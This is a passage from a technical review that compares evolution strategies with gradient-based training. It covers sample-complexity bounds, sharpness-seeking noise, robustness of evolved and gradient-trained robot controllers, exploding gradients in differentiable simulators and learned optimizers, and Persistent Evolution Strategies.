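A more formal comparison comes from Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*. They ask how many samples each kind of noise needs before training gets close to a stationary point, where the slope of the objective is almost zero. Let d be the number of parameters, p the number of values that make up an action, H the number of steps in an episode, and τ the squared slope at which training may stop. Up to constant factors, the number of samples is at most

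- d²/τ³ for noise in the parameters, and
- p²H⁴/τ⁴ for noise in the actions.

The second bound does not depend on the number of parameters because the programmer knows the network. Once the samples show which action would have been better, the network's derivatives give the parameter change that produces it, without further trials. The first bound does not depend on the length of the episode because a trial of a perturbed network returns one total, however long the episode lasts. Vemula and colleagues assume that this total stays within a fixed range as episodes get longer.

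If you ignore τ and the constants, the bounds are equal when d = pH². For a robot with six motors, that is 600 parameters for an episode of 10 steps and six million for an episode of 1,000 steps. These figures show the direction of the trade-off but are not a sound basis for choosing a method, because both bounds are upper limits and a method may need far fewer samples. The fourth power of H also applies to an algorithm that changes one randomly chosen action per episode, whereas TRPO and PPO randomize every action. However, Vemula and colleagues cite a result by Stephen Tu and Benjamin Recht showing that some dependence on H is unavoidable for action noise in a simple linear control problem.

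The experiments support both halves of the trade-off. To remove the effect of episode length, Vemula and colleagues turned handwritten digit recognition into a one-step game, with a reward of +1 for naming the digit correctly and −1 otherwise. REINFORCE, which adds noise to the actions, learned faster than a parameter-noise method on a network with 21,840 parameters. Supervised learning, which is given the right answer, serves as an upper reference in these one-step tests. In a linear regression task, action noise did worse than supervised learning but better than parameter noise, and its disadvantage relative to supervised learning did not grow with the number of parameters.

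They then varied the length of the episode on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, using linear policies with 16 and 102 weights respectively. Action noise did better in short episodes and parameter noise did better in long ones, where the longest they tried was 200 steps. The ES results on the MuJoCo tasks fit this pattern, since episodes there can last 1,000 steps.

This analysis does not show which method escapes local optima, because a local optimum is a stationary point and so counts as a success. It also treats noise only as a way to estimate a slope, although wide noise changes which slope the method climbs.

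### Five landscapes that separate ES from ordinary gradient ascent

For a smooth score and a fairly small σ, the cloud average J(θ) that ES improves is related to the score f(θ) of the central network by

J(θ) ≈ f(θ) + (σ²/2) · (sum of the curvatures of f in all parameter directions).

The curvature is negative at the top of a hill, and more negative when the hill is sharper. ES therefore climbs the score minus a penalty for sharpness, and the penalty grows with the square of the noise scale. On the parabola in the first section, the penalty was the same everywhere, so it made no difference.

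Suppose networks score 10 in a gap 0.01 wide, 6 on a plateau 1 wide, and zero elsewhere. A cloud with σ = 0.1 centred on the gap has only 4% of its networks inside it, so its average score is 0.4. Centred on the plateau, the same cloud averages almost 6, so ES with this noise scale strongly favours the plateau. With σ = 0.001, nearly the whole cloud fits into the gap, and ES favours the gap instead.

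Lehman and colleagues built five artificial two-parameter landscapes to show the consequences of this. They compared ES at several noise scales with finite-difference gradient ascent.

| Landscape | Wide cloud | Narrower cloud | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut: a hill whose summit is a hole with zero score | σ = 0.16: the centre settles in the middle of the hole | σ = 0.04: stays far enough out for the edge of the cloud to avoid the hole; σ = 0.002: sits at the rim | Stops at the rim |
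| Narrowing Path: the score rises along a path that gets thinner | σ = 0.12: stops early | Gets further as σ falls | Follows the whole path |
| Fleeting Peaks: small local peaks on the way to the highest region | σ = 0.16: passes over them and reaches the highest region | σ = 0.048: hops from peak to peak and sticks at the last; σ = 0.002: sticks at the first | Sticks at the first |
| Gradient Gap: a strip of zero score with higher ground beyond it | σ = 0.18: crosses | Does not cross | Does not cross |
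| Gradient Cliff: the same strip with nothing beyond it | Stays on the high ground | Stays | Stays |

Wide noise helps on Fleeting Peaks and the Gradient Gap. On Fleeting Peaks, the small peaks are too narrow to add much to the average score of a wide cloud of networks, so they hardly affect its path. On the Gradient Gap, a few networks at the edge of the cloud land on the far side of the gap and score well, which pulls the centre across.

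Wide noise hurts ES on the Narrowing Path because fewer of the perturbed networks stay on the path as it narrows. Such and colleagues gave the same explanation for why ES robots could not get through the narrow corridor of the maze. Finite differences scores higher on the Narrowing Path because it doesn't require the neighbouring points to be good.

On the Donut with σ = 0.16, most of the cloud lies on the high ring around the hole, so the average score is high even though the centre scores zero. People who train with ES commonly use only the central network afterwards, which here would be the worst point on the hill.

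Gradient methods can also cross the gap if they use momentum, a common addition that keeps the parameters moving in the direction of recent steps. With momentum of at least 0.8, finite differences crossed the Gradient Gap. On the Gradient Cliff, however, the same momentum carried the search into the zero region, because momentum depends only on past steps. Wide ES stayed where it was because its cloud includes samples from the other side. Lehman and colleagues note that the population of a genetic algorithm could also cross a gap only when there is reward beyond it.

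It is hard to say which landscape a real task resembles. The curvature formula suggests that a wide cloud does well if good solutions occupy broad regions, but two-parameter pictures can't show how often good solutions do so in networks with thousands of parameters.

### Which humanoid controllers survive random changes

To see whether the preference for broad regions appears in a larger problem, Lehman and colleagues measured parameter robustness, meaning how much performance survives when the trained parameters are randomly changed. They compared ES, TRPO and a genetic algorithm on the three-dimensional humanoid, with about 167,000 weights in each network. The procedure was as follows:

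1. Train ten networks with each method until they score about 6,000, the level at which earlier work considers the task solved.
2. Measure each network's score precisely by averaging 1,000 episodes.
3. Make 1,000 copies of the network and add normally distributed noise with σ = 0.02 to every weight.
4. Average the score of each copy over 100 episodes.
5. Divide the median score of the copies by the score of the original.

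A result of 0.5 would mean that the typical perturbed copy performs half as well as the original. If the scores weren't matched first, a better walker might look more robust only because it started with a higher score.

The ES networks were significantly more robust than those from TRPO and the genetic algorithm (p < 0.01), and TRPO's networks were significantly more robust than the genetic algorithm's (p < 0.01). TRPO's networks kept more of their performance than the genetic algorithm's even when Lehman and colleagues tested the genetic algorithm's networks with the noise used in their training (σ = 0.00224) and TRPO's with noise nine times as large.

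Avoiding backpropagation therefore does not explain robustness, since the genetic algorithm uses no gradients of any kind and came last, while TRPO backpropagates and came second. The important difference between ES and the genetic algorithm is what they select for. ES raises the average score of all its perturbed networks, and that average drops whenever small changes do damage. The genetic algorithm always keeps its best network, even a fragile one, until another beats it. More generally, Lehman and colleagues note that evolution tends to favour robust solutions if mutation is strong and the best individual is not automatically kept.

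The size of the ES advantage should be interpreted cautiously, because the test used exactly the kind and amount of noise that ES had trained with, and neither TRPO nor the genetic algorithm had trained with that noise. Lehman and colleagues could not remove this difference by training the genetic algorithm with σ = 0.02, because mutations of that size rarely preserved a good walker and evolution became unstable. A fixed amount of noise also tests networks with small weights more harshly than those with large weights, and the robustness score does not correct for this.

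The methods also used very different amounts of simulation. ES ran one million episodes and the genetic algorithm about 62.5 million. TRPO ran about 21.5 million time steps, or the equivalent of 21,500 episodes of 1,000 steps. Longer training alone can't explain the ranking, since the genetic algorithm had by far the most episodes and the least robust networks. But the experiment doesn't show how robust TRPO's networks would have been after as much simulation as ES.

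### When evolution amounts to gradient descent with noise

At first sight, a theoretical result by physicists and computer scientists seems to contradict all this. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove that a simple form of evolution is equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise if the mutations are small enough. Their procedure uses a single network with parameters x and a loss U(x):

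1. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter.
2. If the loss has not risen, keep the new network.
3. If the loss has risen by ΔU, keep the new network with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise go back to the old one.

The number β sets how strict the selection is. In the limit of small σ, the parameters change over time according to

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U(x) + random noise,

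which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. No step in the procedure calculates a slope. The slope enters through the rejections, because on sloping ground the procedure turns down more of the uphill mutations than the downhill ones, and the mutations that remain drift downhill on average.

If β is infinite, the procedure rejects every mutation that raises the loss. The drift is still in the direction of steepest descent, but its length is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, per attempted mutation, regardless of how steep the slope is. This resembles a variant of gradient descent that limits the size of each step.

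Whitelam and colleagues checked the equivalence by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. In one test, they evolved a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters 100 separate times. Averaged over these runs, each parameter was almost identical to its value under gradient descent, with individual runs scattered on either side. This scatter is unavoidable because a mutation to this many parameters has a typical length of about 87σ, of which only 0.4σ is useful drift. With larger mutations the equivalence broke down, but the networks could still learn until the mutations became too large for any progress.

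Both results hold because Whitelam and colleagues assume that the noise scale σ is small compared with the features of the loss surface, while Lehman and colleagues find their effects when it is not. The sharpness penalty in J shrinks with σ², so the preference for broad regions disappears as σ approaches zero. Lehman and colleagues saw this on the Donut, where ES with σ = 0.002 behaved much like finite differences.

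Whether a given σ counts as small depends on the network and the task. The humanoid network has 167,000 weights, so a noise scale of 0.02 per weight moves it about 8 units in parameter space, while the genetic algorithm's 0.00224 moves it about 0.9. This difference may partly explain why the genetic algorithm found less robust walkers, though neither paper measured how close its method was to the small-mutation limit.

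Whitelam and colleagues also study a different procedure from ES, in which a single network mutates and each mutation is either kept or rejected. ES combines a whole population into a single update, so their theorem does not directly cover it, although they cite other work that derives a similar limit for ES.

Even in the limit where evolution turns into gradient descent, the amount of noise affects where the network ends up. With finite β, training sometimes accepts mutations that increase the loss, so the network can escape a local optimum. Over a long enough run, it spends time at each point in proportion to e^(−βU), and therefore more time in a broad valley than in an equally deep narrow one, which contains fewer points. With infinite β, training never accepts mutations that increase the loss, and if mutations are small, the network may stay stuck in a local optimum for good.

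### Gradient-based methods that seek flat regions

A flat region of parameter space is one in which the score changes little when the parameters change. ES with wide noise looks for such regions, but backpropagation can do the same if the objective rewards it. Where f is differentiable, the slope of J is

∇J(θ) = E[∇f(θ + σε)],

the average of the ordinary gradients at the perturbed points. A program can therefore add noise to the parameters, backpropagate through the perturbed network and average the results. It then climbs exactly the same smoothed objective as ES. For a reward that it cannot differentiate, the program can use a policy gradient at each perturbed point instead, which smooths over parameter noise and action noise together.

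Sharpness-aware minimization, which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a well-known gradient-based method with a related aim. It looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

1. Compute the gradient at the current parameters.
2. Move a fixed short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original parameters and apply the second gradient to them.

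Sharpness-aware minimization takes two backward passes per update instead of one, but it doesn't need a large population. It guards against approximately the worst small change to the parameters, whereas ES guards against the average random change. A network can withstand nearly all random changes and still fail when its parameters move in one particular direction, because a random change in 167,000 dimensions will hardly ever point that way.

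Lehman and colleagues mention two other gradient-based methods related to ES. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds normally distributed noise to each gradient update, so the parameters move through a range of good solutions over time. Some policy-gradient methods add noise to the parameters to improve exploration, and Lehman and colleagues suggest that researchers could modify these methods to also favour robust solutions.

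The humanoid test included none of these methods. It compared ES, which trains under random parameter changes, with TRPO trained without parameter noise. Training TRPO with parameter noise of σ = 0.02 would show how much of the ES advantage comes from the noise alone. If the advantage disappeared, practitioners could get the same robustness from backpropagation, probably with far less simulation.

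The practical value of this robustness is also uncertain. Lehman and colleagues suggest that robust networks might be easier to compress, because their weights need less numerical precision. They also speculate that a network that tolerates changes to its parameters might tolerate noise in its environment, but they tested the humanoids only in the simulator used for training.

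## Controllers tested in conditions they were not trained for

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in training and in use. For a robot, this could be a push, a faulty sensor, a longer leg or an unfamiliar building. Evolved controllers might cope with such changes better than gradient-trained ones for two reasons. An evolution strategy (ES) randomly changes a controller's parameters during training, which may also help the controller tolerate other changes. Researchers who evolve controllers also often vary the environment during training. Gradient-based methods can train in varied environments too, so only the first reason concerns the training method.

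A controller that tolerates changes to its parameters may not tolerate changes in its conditions. Suppose a neuron multiplies a sensor reading of 1 by a weight of 10. Changing the weight by 0.1 changes the result by 0.1, but changing the reading by 0.1 changes the result by 1. The neuron therefore tolerates parameter noise but amplifies sensor noise. Lengthening a robot's leg is even less like parameter noise, because it changes the effect of the robot's actions rather than how the network chooses them.

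### Evolving controllers under varied conditions

Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018), in *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, looked for a way to evolve controllers that work in new conditions without further training. Ideally, a controller's fitness would be its average performance over all possible conditions. Calculating this usually takes too much computation, so they averaged over a few randomly chosen conditions instead.

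A small sample of starting positions makes the fitness noisy. Suppose one controller can balance a pole from 60% of all starting positions and another from 50%. If each is tested on its own 20 random starts, the worse controller will score higher in about one comparison in five. The noise also depends on the controller, because a start that is easy for one may be hard for another.

Pagliuca and Nolfi handle the noise as follows:

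1. Draw a set of random conditions and test every controller in the generation on the same set.
2. After a chosen number of generations, replace the set with a new one.
3. Test the best controller of each generation on a separate, larger set of validation conditions.
4. At the end, keep the controller with the highest validation score, whichever generation it came from.

When all controllers in a generation start from the same conditions, none wins just because its rivals had harder starts. Replacing the conditions between generations removes controllers that suit only one set. The validation set then gives a more precise score. For a controller that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 starts and 2 points with 500.

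The main test is a harder version of a classic balancing problem. A cart on a 4.8-metre track carries two hinged poles, and a small network must keep both upright by pushing the cart left or right. The network receives the cart's position and the poles' angles, but not their speeds. Each episode begins with random positions and speeds. Performance is the fraction of 1,000 time steps for which the cart and poles stay within their limits, averaged over 500 validation starts.

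The comparison covers five gradient-free algorithms, including CMA-ES and NEAT. The exponential natural evolution strategy (xNES) is similar to CMA-ES, and its separable version (sNES) is a simpler variant for large networks. The fifth, stochastic steady state (SSS), mutates individual networks and keeps the best. The table gives average performance over 40 runs, in which each controller had 20 starts during evolution.

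| Algorithm | What it improves | Same starts throughout | New starts every generation | Best of six schedules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | A distribution of networks | 0.364 | 0.455 | 0.571 |
| xNES | A distribution of networks | 0.521 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| sNES | A distribution of networks | 0.325 | 0.483 | 0.483 |
| SSS | Individual networks | 0.043 | 0.151 | 0.335 |
| NEAT | Individual networks | 0.174 | 0.166 | 0.194 |

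Changing the starting conditions helped every algorithm except NEAT. CMA-ES and SSS did best when the starting conditions changed every 10 to 50 generations, probably because constant change makes selection too erratic.

The score also depended on the number of starts per controller. With new starts every generation, xNES scored 0.087 with one start per controller, 0.607 with 100 and 0.517 with 1,000. The total number of episodes was fixed at 32 million, so testing each controller from more starts left fewer generations for improvement.

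In the second task, a network drove a simulated racing car from random starting points on a single circuit. Each controller had three episodes during evolution and 25 in validation. The best CMA-ES controller scored 5,078, based on distance travelled with penalties for leaving the track and spinning. Inferno, the best human-written driver available for that circuit, scored 4,659, and the best NEAT controller scored 4,581. In the third task, ten identical robots collected food and carried it to a nest, with the nest and the robots in new places each time. CMA-ES, xNES and sNES did better than SSS and NEAT. (The paper gives a p-value above 0.05 for this difference, which is probably a misprint.)

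The advantage of CMA-ES and xNES in all three tasks fits the idea that selecting a whole distribution of networks favours robust ones. Pagliuca and Nolfi suggest that networks that tolerate parameter changes might also tolerate environmental changes, and cite a similar finding about yeast genes. But they also point out that these algorithms estimate a gradient, which may explain the advantage instead, and they leave the question to future research. On the balancing task, the three distribution-based algorithms were ahead from the start of evolution, so they may simply be better optimizers.

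The validation conditions were new samples from the same ranges as the training conditions, so success doesn't show that a controller can handle anything outside those ranges. The same validation episodes also seem to have served both to choose the best controller and to measure its performance. This would inflate the scores somewhat, especially in the racing and food tasks, which had only 25 and 20 validation episodes. The comparison included no gradient-trained controller, so the experiments can't show whether evolution has an advantage over backpropagation.

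### Controllers for many body shapes

A robot's body can also change, for example through damage. *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations* (Triebold and Yaman, 2024) used xNES to evolve controllers for a simulated cart-pole with varying pole length and mass, and for three simulated walking robots with varying leg dimensions. The controller received no information about which body it had.

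In each generation, the program scored all candidates on a new body. It then tested the best candidate on every training body and kept it if its average score was the highest so far. When progress stalled, the program set aside the bodies on which the current controller did much worse than average, and later evolved another controller for them.

Training on more bodies made controllers more general. When the number of training bodies rose from 1 to 64, the pole controller went from doing well on 37% of a wide set of test bodies to 69%. The controller for the four-legged Ant robot went from doing well on 14 test bodies to 112. However, the Ant's median score on the standard body fell from 1,482 to 562. The pole controller's median score on its standard body did not fall, perhaps because the task is easier.

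Controllers generalized best when Triebold and Yaman moved through the range of bodies in small, regular steps, and worst when the steps were large and random.

Using one body per generation also took fewer evaluations than testing every candidate on every body. For the two-legged Bipedal Walker with 64 training bodies, it needed about 87 evaluations per generation, compared with 1,472 for full testing. It got better results after about 170,000 evaluations than full testing did after about 290,000.

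The word "generalist" slightly overstates the results for the walking robots. With 64 training bodies, the method produced between two and three controllers on average for the Ant and the Bipedal Walker, and about three for another two-legged robot. Someone would still have to choose the right controller for a damaged robot. The bodies also varied only within a range set by hand, and all legs changed equally, whereas real damage often affects only one leg.

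Triebold and Yaman held the optimizer constant and varied the training conditions, so their results are good evidence that varied training helps. But they used no gradient-based method, so the results don't show that evolution is needed. *NEAT and HyperNEAT Based Design for Soft Actuator Controllers*, by Alcaraz-Herrera, Balaz and colleagues (2025), has the same limitation. They tested evolved controllers on soft robot bodies that the controllers had not been optimized for, but their only baseline was a genetic algorithm.

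### NEAT against a gradient-trained rover

*NEAT-Driven Autonomous Rover Navigation in Complex Environments* (Shrestha and Bhattarai, 2025) compares evolution with a gradient-based method by training a simulated rover with NEAT and with soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC uses backpropagation to train a policy and a network that predicts future reward. It learns from stored past experience and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Both methods had equivalent sensor readings and the same reward structure, and the obstacles and goals changed between episodes. The third column of results is for a simple hand-written rule, such as going to the nearest unexplored room.

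| Task | NEAT | SAC | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit all the target rooms in a building and return | 92% | 90% | 60% |
| Find at least three of four survivors outdoors | 78% | 72% | 50% |
| Reach all five inspection points at an industrial site | 55% | 50% | 30% |

The differences between NEAT and SAC are too small to show that either is better. There were 50 test trials in the building, so 92% and 90% are 46 and 45 successes. Shrestha and Bhattarai don't give the number of trials for the other tasks. Even with 100 trials per method, the standard error of the outdoor difference would be about six percentage points, as large as the difference. They also don't say how many times they trained each method, although they report that some outdoor NEAT runs needed far more generations than others.

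The training was also unequal. When progress stalled in the building, Shrestha and Bhattarai raised NEAT's mutation rates for 20 generations. Outdoors, they replaced the five worst networks with new ones every 100 generations. They first trained SAC in a smaller area with one survivor. The 78% for NEAT matches a run that began with the best controller from the building, while a run without that controller reached 75%. NEAT may also have used much more simulation, with up to 90 million steps outdoors (30,000 episodes of up to 3,000 steps each) compared with about 10 million for SAC.

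Other choices made more difference than the optimizer. Without a reward for exploring new areas, NEAT's outdoor success rate fell to about 50%. Further training with PPO, a policy-gradient method, raised the success rate of the best controller evolved with NEAT for the industrial site from 55% to 70%, a gain three times the gap between NEAT and SAC.

Most of the trials used new layouts of the same kind as in training, which is a mild form of distribution shift. In one harder test, the outdoor NEAT controller searched a forest without retraining and found two of three survivors on average. Shrestha and Bhattarai report no SAC result for the forest. They found that a building controller evolved without moving obstacles was slightly less robust when they added some later, which again suggests that the training conditions affect robustness.

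### Gradient-based training under varied conditions

Gradient-based robot training usually prepares controllers for changed conditions through domain randomization, which means varying the simulator during training. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists common things to vary, including mass, friction, motor strength, sensor noise, delays and external pushes. It also warns that a controller trained across very different conditions may be too cautious on the normal robot, the same trade-off that Triebold and Yaman found with evolution.

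Varied training also helps with PPO. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), controllers trained with PPO in one fixed environment kept improving there but did worse in environments with different mass, friction or gravity. Domain randomization consistently improved performance in the new environments. So did a hybrid method that trains the controller with PPO but adjusts the reward according to total scores in other environments.

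Gradient-trained controllers don't always need varied training to withstand disturbance. *SmallSatSim* (2026) tested PPO controllers on a simulated free-flying robot in microgravity, with five training runs for each version. The controllers succeeded in every test episode, including those with altered thrusters and outside forces, whether or not they had trained with such changes. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

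Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*. They trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it, on 18 simulated control tasks. Each method trained both with normal physics and with four increasingly wide ranges of randomization. Body mass varied by up to 15% either way in the narrowest range, and from 0.5 to 1.8 times its normal value in the widest. They then tested the controllers, without further training, in 15 environments close to normal and 15 further from it.

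All three methods could benefit from randomization, and none benefited consistently more than the others. A wider range of randomization was not always better, even when it covered the test conditions. When the task was to spin an object with a robotic finger, the narrowest range worked well in the more distant environments, even though it did not cover them. A wide range makes the task harder to learn and leaves less experience of each condition. The transfer results come only from each method's best training run, so they do not show how often training goes badly.

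Hamed and colleagues included no evolutionary method, and neither Pagliuca and Nolfi nor Triebold and Yaman included a gradient-based one. Comparing scores across these papers wouldn't show which kind of method copes better with untrained conditions, because the tasks and the ranges of conditions differ. To isolate the effect of the optimizer, an experiment would have to train ES and a policy gradient on the same range of randomized conditions, then test both outside that range without further training.

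The optimizer can still matter a great deal. On the balancing task, xNES scored 0.521 with the same 20 starts throughout, while NEAT scored at most 0.194 on any schedule. Both are gradient-free, so this gap isn't evidence about backpropagation.

### Does parameter robustness carry over?

No experiment described so far shows that tolerance of parameter changes leads to tolerance of environmental changes. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It compares ES and a genetic algorithm with PPO, three PPO variants designed for changing tasks, and a version of PPO that trains a population. Each run went through 20 tasks in a row, which were either all different or alternated between two. Between tasks, the researchers added a fixed error to the sensor readings, changed the physics or the environment, or reversed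 the actions.

They also measured parameter robustness after each task. They changed each layer's weights in a random direction and recorded how large the change had to be, relative to the size of the weights, before half of the altered networks failed. This relative measure is fairer to networks with small weights than the fixed noise that Lehman and colleagues used on the humanoid. ES again produced the most robust networks.

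Nisioti and colleagues scored each method by how well it learned each task, minus how much it later forgot. ES had the highest score and significantly beat every gradient-based method in 8 of 18 settings, while no gradient-based method did the same against the evolutionary ones. Methods scored higher when more slightly altered copies of their networks could solve both the current task and the next one.

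This is still only a correlation, and the methods differ in many other ways. The score also measures learning and forgetting while training continues after each change, so it doesn't show how a finished controller would cope with a new condition. That matters because a robot that breaks a leg far from its operators may have no chance to retrain.

Parameter robustness also did not help with every change. When Nisioti and colleagues reversed the actions on two simple control tasks, Acrobot and MountainCar, ES learned only one of the two versions. After the switch, its perturbed networks all scored almost the same, so ES had no information about which way to change the parameters.

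## Learned optimizers and differentiable simulators: when exact gradients mislead

The gradient-based robot controllers in the previous sections learned from sampled rewards because ordinary simulators provide no derivatives. A differentiable simulator provides them, so backpropagation can run from the final reward through every step of the simulated physics to the controller's parameters.

These derivatives often speed up training a great deal. But over a long simulation, a derivative can be correct and still be useless for training, even if the score measures exactly what the designers want. The same happens with learned optimizers, which are small neural networks that train other neural networks.

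### Exploding and vanishing gradients

Suppose a system has one variable, and each step multiplies it by a fixed number:

x(t+1) = a · x(t).

After 100 steps, x has been multiplied by a¹⁰⁰, which is also the derivative of the final value with respect to the starting value. For a = 1.1, this derivative is about 13,800, so the gradient explodes and an ordinary learning rate produces an enormous update. For a = 0.9, it is about 0.00003, so the gradient vanishes and training gets almost no information about the early steps.

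Real systems have many variables, so a table of derivatives called a Jacobian takes the place of a. It lists how each variable after a step depends on each variable before it. The effect of the state at step k on the state at step t is the product of all the Jacobians in between:

J(t) · J(t−1) · … · J(k+1).

*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces exploding gradients to the eigenvalues of these Jacobians, which are the factors by which a step stretches or shrinks the state in particular directions. Their product tends to grow exponentially with the number of steps if the largest eigenvalue is usually above 1, and shrinks if all the eigenvalues are below 1.

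The large derivative in the one-variable example is informative because x really does grow, but a large derivative in a chaotic system is not. One such system repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1, dropping the whole-number part each time. After 50 rounds, the derivative is 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, yet the result still lies between 0 and 1. The derivative correctly predicts the effect of changes smaller than about 10⁻¹⁵, but any step large enough to be useful gives an unrelated result.

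Adding noise to the parameters and averaging the scores can smooth out such a landscape, but backpropagation may still estimate the smoothed slope badly. Metz and colleagues illustrate this with a wide bowl covered in fine ripples,

loss(x) = (x/10)² + 0.1 · sin(cx) + 0.1,

smoothed with noise of σ = 0.3. Suppose c = 100 and x = 5. The bowl has a slope of 0.1, while the slope of the ripples swings between −10 and 10. Averaging exact slopes at random nearby points would take about 5,000 samples to bring the standard error down to 0.1. The mirrored pairs that ES uses would need only about eight, because they compare heights, and the ripples never change the height by more than 0.2. With finer ripples, backpropagation needs even more samples, but ES does not.

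Metz and colleagues found the same pattern with the four-legged Ant robot in Brax, a differentiable physics simulator. The loss along a random line through the controller's parameters was smooth after a few simulation steps and jagged after more. Averaging over the controller's random actions made an eight-step loss look smooth again, but the variance of the gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

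Whether the gradients exploded depended on the starting parameters. With an ordinary random start, many eigenvalues were above 1 and the gradients exploded. When Metz and colleagues multiplied the same starting parameters by 0.01, the gradients did not explode. They note, however, that training generally moves a system towards its unstable regions, so the gradients may still explode later.

### Training an optimizer

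Adam and other standard optimizers use a fixed formula to turn gradients into parameter changes. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a neural network. In an earlier paper, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, they used a network with one hidden layer of 32 units and about 1,000 parameters. It handles each parameter of the target network separately:

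1. It takes in the parameter's gradient and current value, running averages of its past gradients, and the step number.
2. It puts out a direction and the logarithm of a learning rate.
3. The program multiplies the direction by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameter.

With a learned optimizer, inner training adjusts the target network, and outer training adjusts the optimizer so that inner training goes better. The outer loss is the target network's average loss during inner training. Calculating its exact gradient requires backpropagating through every inner step, which again involves a product of Jacobians.

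For example, suppose the target has a single parameter w and a loss of hw²/2, and the optimizer is plain gradient descent with learning rate θ. Each step multiplies w by 1 − θh, which plays the role of a. If θh is 0.1, the factor is 0.9 and the influence of early steps fades. If θh is 2.1, the factor is −1.1 and the gradient explodes.

The outer loss also becomes jagged when the inner loss has more than one valley. Metz and colleagues ran gradient descent with momentum on a curve with two valleys. At low momentum the parameter settled in the first valley, and at higher momentum it rolled through to the deeper second one. At still higher momentum it swung back and forth before settling in one of them. As they increased the number of inner steps, the final loss came to change almost discontinuously at certain momentum values. In a test with a small neural network, changing Adam's learning rate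 by 1% produced drastically different networks within 40 steps.

Metz and colleagues say in the 2021 paper that the outer loss surface was flat and well behaved along many random directions, and that they picked their jagged example from ten candidates.

To train the optimizer, Metz and colleagues smoothed the outer loss by adding noise to the optimizer's parameters. They estimated the slope of the smoothed loss in two ways, by backpropagating at the perturbed parameters and with the ES formula. Both estimates are right on average, so they averaged the two, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance. If two independent estimates have variances of 1 and 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined variance is 0.8, lower than either estimate's.

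Early in outer training, the variance of the backpropagation estimate was about 100,000 times smaller than that of ES. Later it was about 10²⁰ times larger, while the variance of ES had barely changed. The weighting therefore moved almost entirely from backpropagation to ES without anyone choosing when to switch.

Metz and colleagues trained their optimizer on small image-recognition networks with about 20,000 parameters. They gradually increased the number of inner training steps covered by each outer gradient from 50 to 10,000. They compared the learned optimizer with Adam, for which they had tried more than 2,000 combinations of eight settings. The learned optimizer did better on most of 100 new tasks with the same type of network. The combined estimator was also more stable and gave better results than backpropagation or ES alone.

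Better gradient estimates did not make up for a poorly chosen outer loss. When Metz and colleagues trained the optimizer to lower the loss on training images, it did so faster than Adam, but the networks it trained did poorly on new images. Training the optimizer to lower the loss on separate validation images fixed this.

### Truncation bias

A common way to avoid exploding gradients is truncated backpropagation, which cuts a long computation into short windows and backpropagates only within each one. This also saves memory and allows more frequent updates. But the gradient omits any effect that appears after the window ends, an error called truncation bias.

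Truncated backpropagation can push training in the wrong direction. Metz and colleagues used it to tune Adam's learning rate, starting near the best value. With short windows, the learning rate fell and the outer loss got worse. The sum of the truncated gradients tended to point away from the true gradient. A lower learning rate can reduce the loss immediately by making the steps less erratic, but the harm from slower progress appears only later.

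Metz and colleagues ran into both problems when they tried to train the Ant robot with gradients from a 400-step simulation. Backpropagating through all 400 steps produced no useful controller, despite an extensive search over settings. When they backpropagated through very short windows of steps, Ant typically learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet. It learned to walk only within a narrow range of intermediate window lengths. Gradient clipping, a common remedy that caps the size of the gradients, did not produce a working controller at any setting they tried. PPO, which does not use the simulator's derivatives, easily outperformed all of these attempts.

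Switching to ES does not remove truncation bias. If each perturbed copy runs for only a few steps before an update, its score also leaves out later effects. Running every copy to the end avoids this, but each update then requires a lot of computation.

### Persistent evolution strategies

Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, found a way to update after every short window without ignoring long-term effects. Their method, Persistent Evolution Strategies (PES), works as follows:

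1. Start N copies of the inner problem, and give each a running total ξ, which begins at zero.
2. Draw new noise ε for each copy, in mirrored pairs.
3. Run each copy for K steps with parameters θ + ε, continuing from where it last stopped.
4. Add ε to that copy's running total ξ.
5. Multiply the copy's loss in this window by ξ, average over all copies, and divide by σ² to estimate the gradient.
6. Update θ and go back to step 2, restarting the copies only when the inner problem ends.

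Truncated ES instead starts all the copies from the same state in each window and multiplies each copy's loss by only the newest noise. It therefore ignores the effect that earlier noise would have had on the current state.

For example, suppose θ is used in two windows. The loss in the first window equals the value of θ used there, and the loss in the second equals −3 times that first value. Raising θ therefore increases the first loss but reduces the second by three times as much. The true slope is 1 − 3 = −2, so θ should go up. Truncated ES lowers θ instead, because it finds a slope of 1 in the first window and 0 in the second, where the new noise has no effect on the loss. PES multiplies the second loss by the summed noise from both windows, ε₁ + ε₂, which on average recovers the missing −3 and gives the correct total.

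Vicol and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average for a smoothed version of the loss if θ stays fixed. In practice, θ changes after every window, so each copy's state partly reflects older parameters. Small learning rates limit this error. The estimate can also become noisier with more windows, because ξ accumulates more noise. Adding the exact gradient from the latest window reduced the variance by a factor of 10 to 100 in one test, but this requires a differentiable loss.

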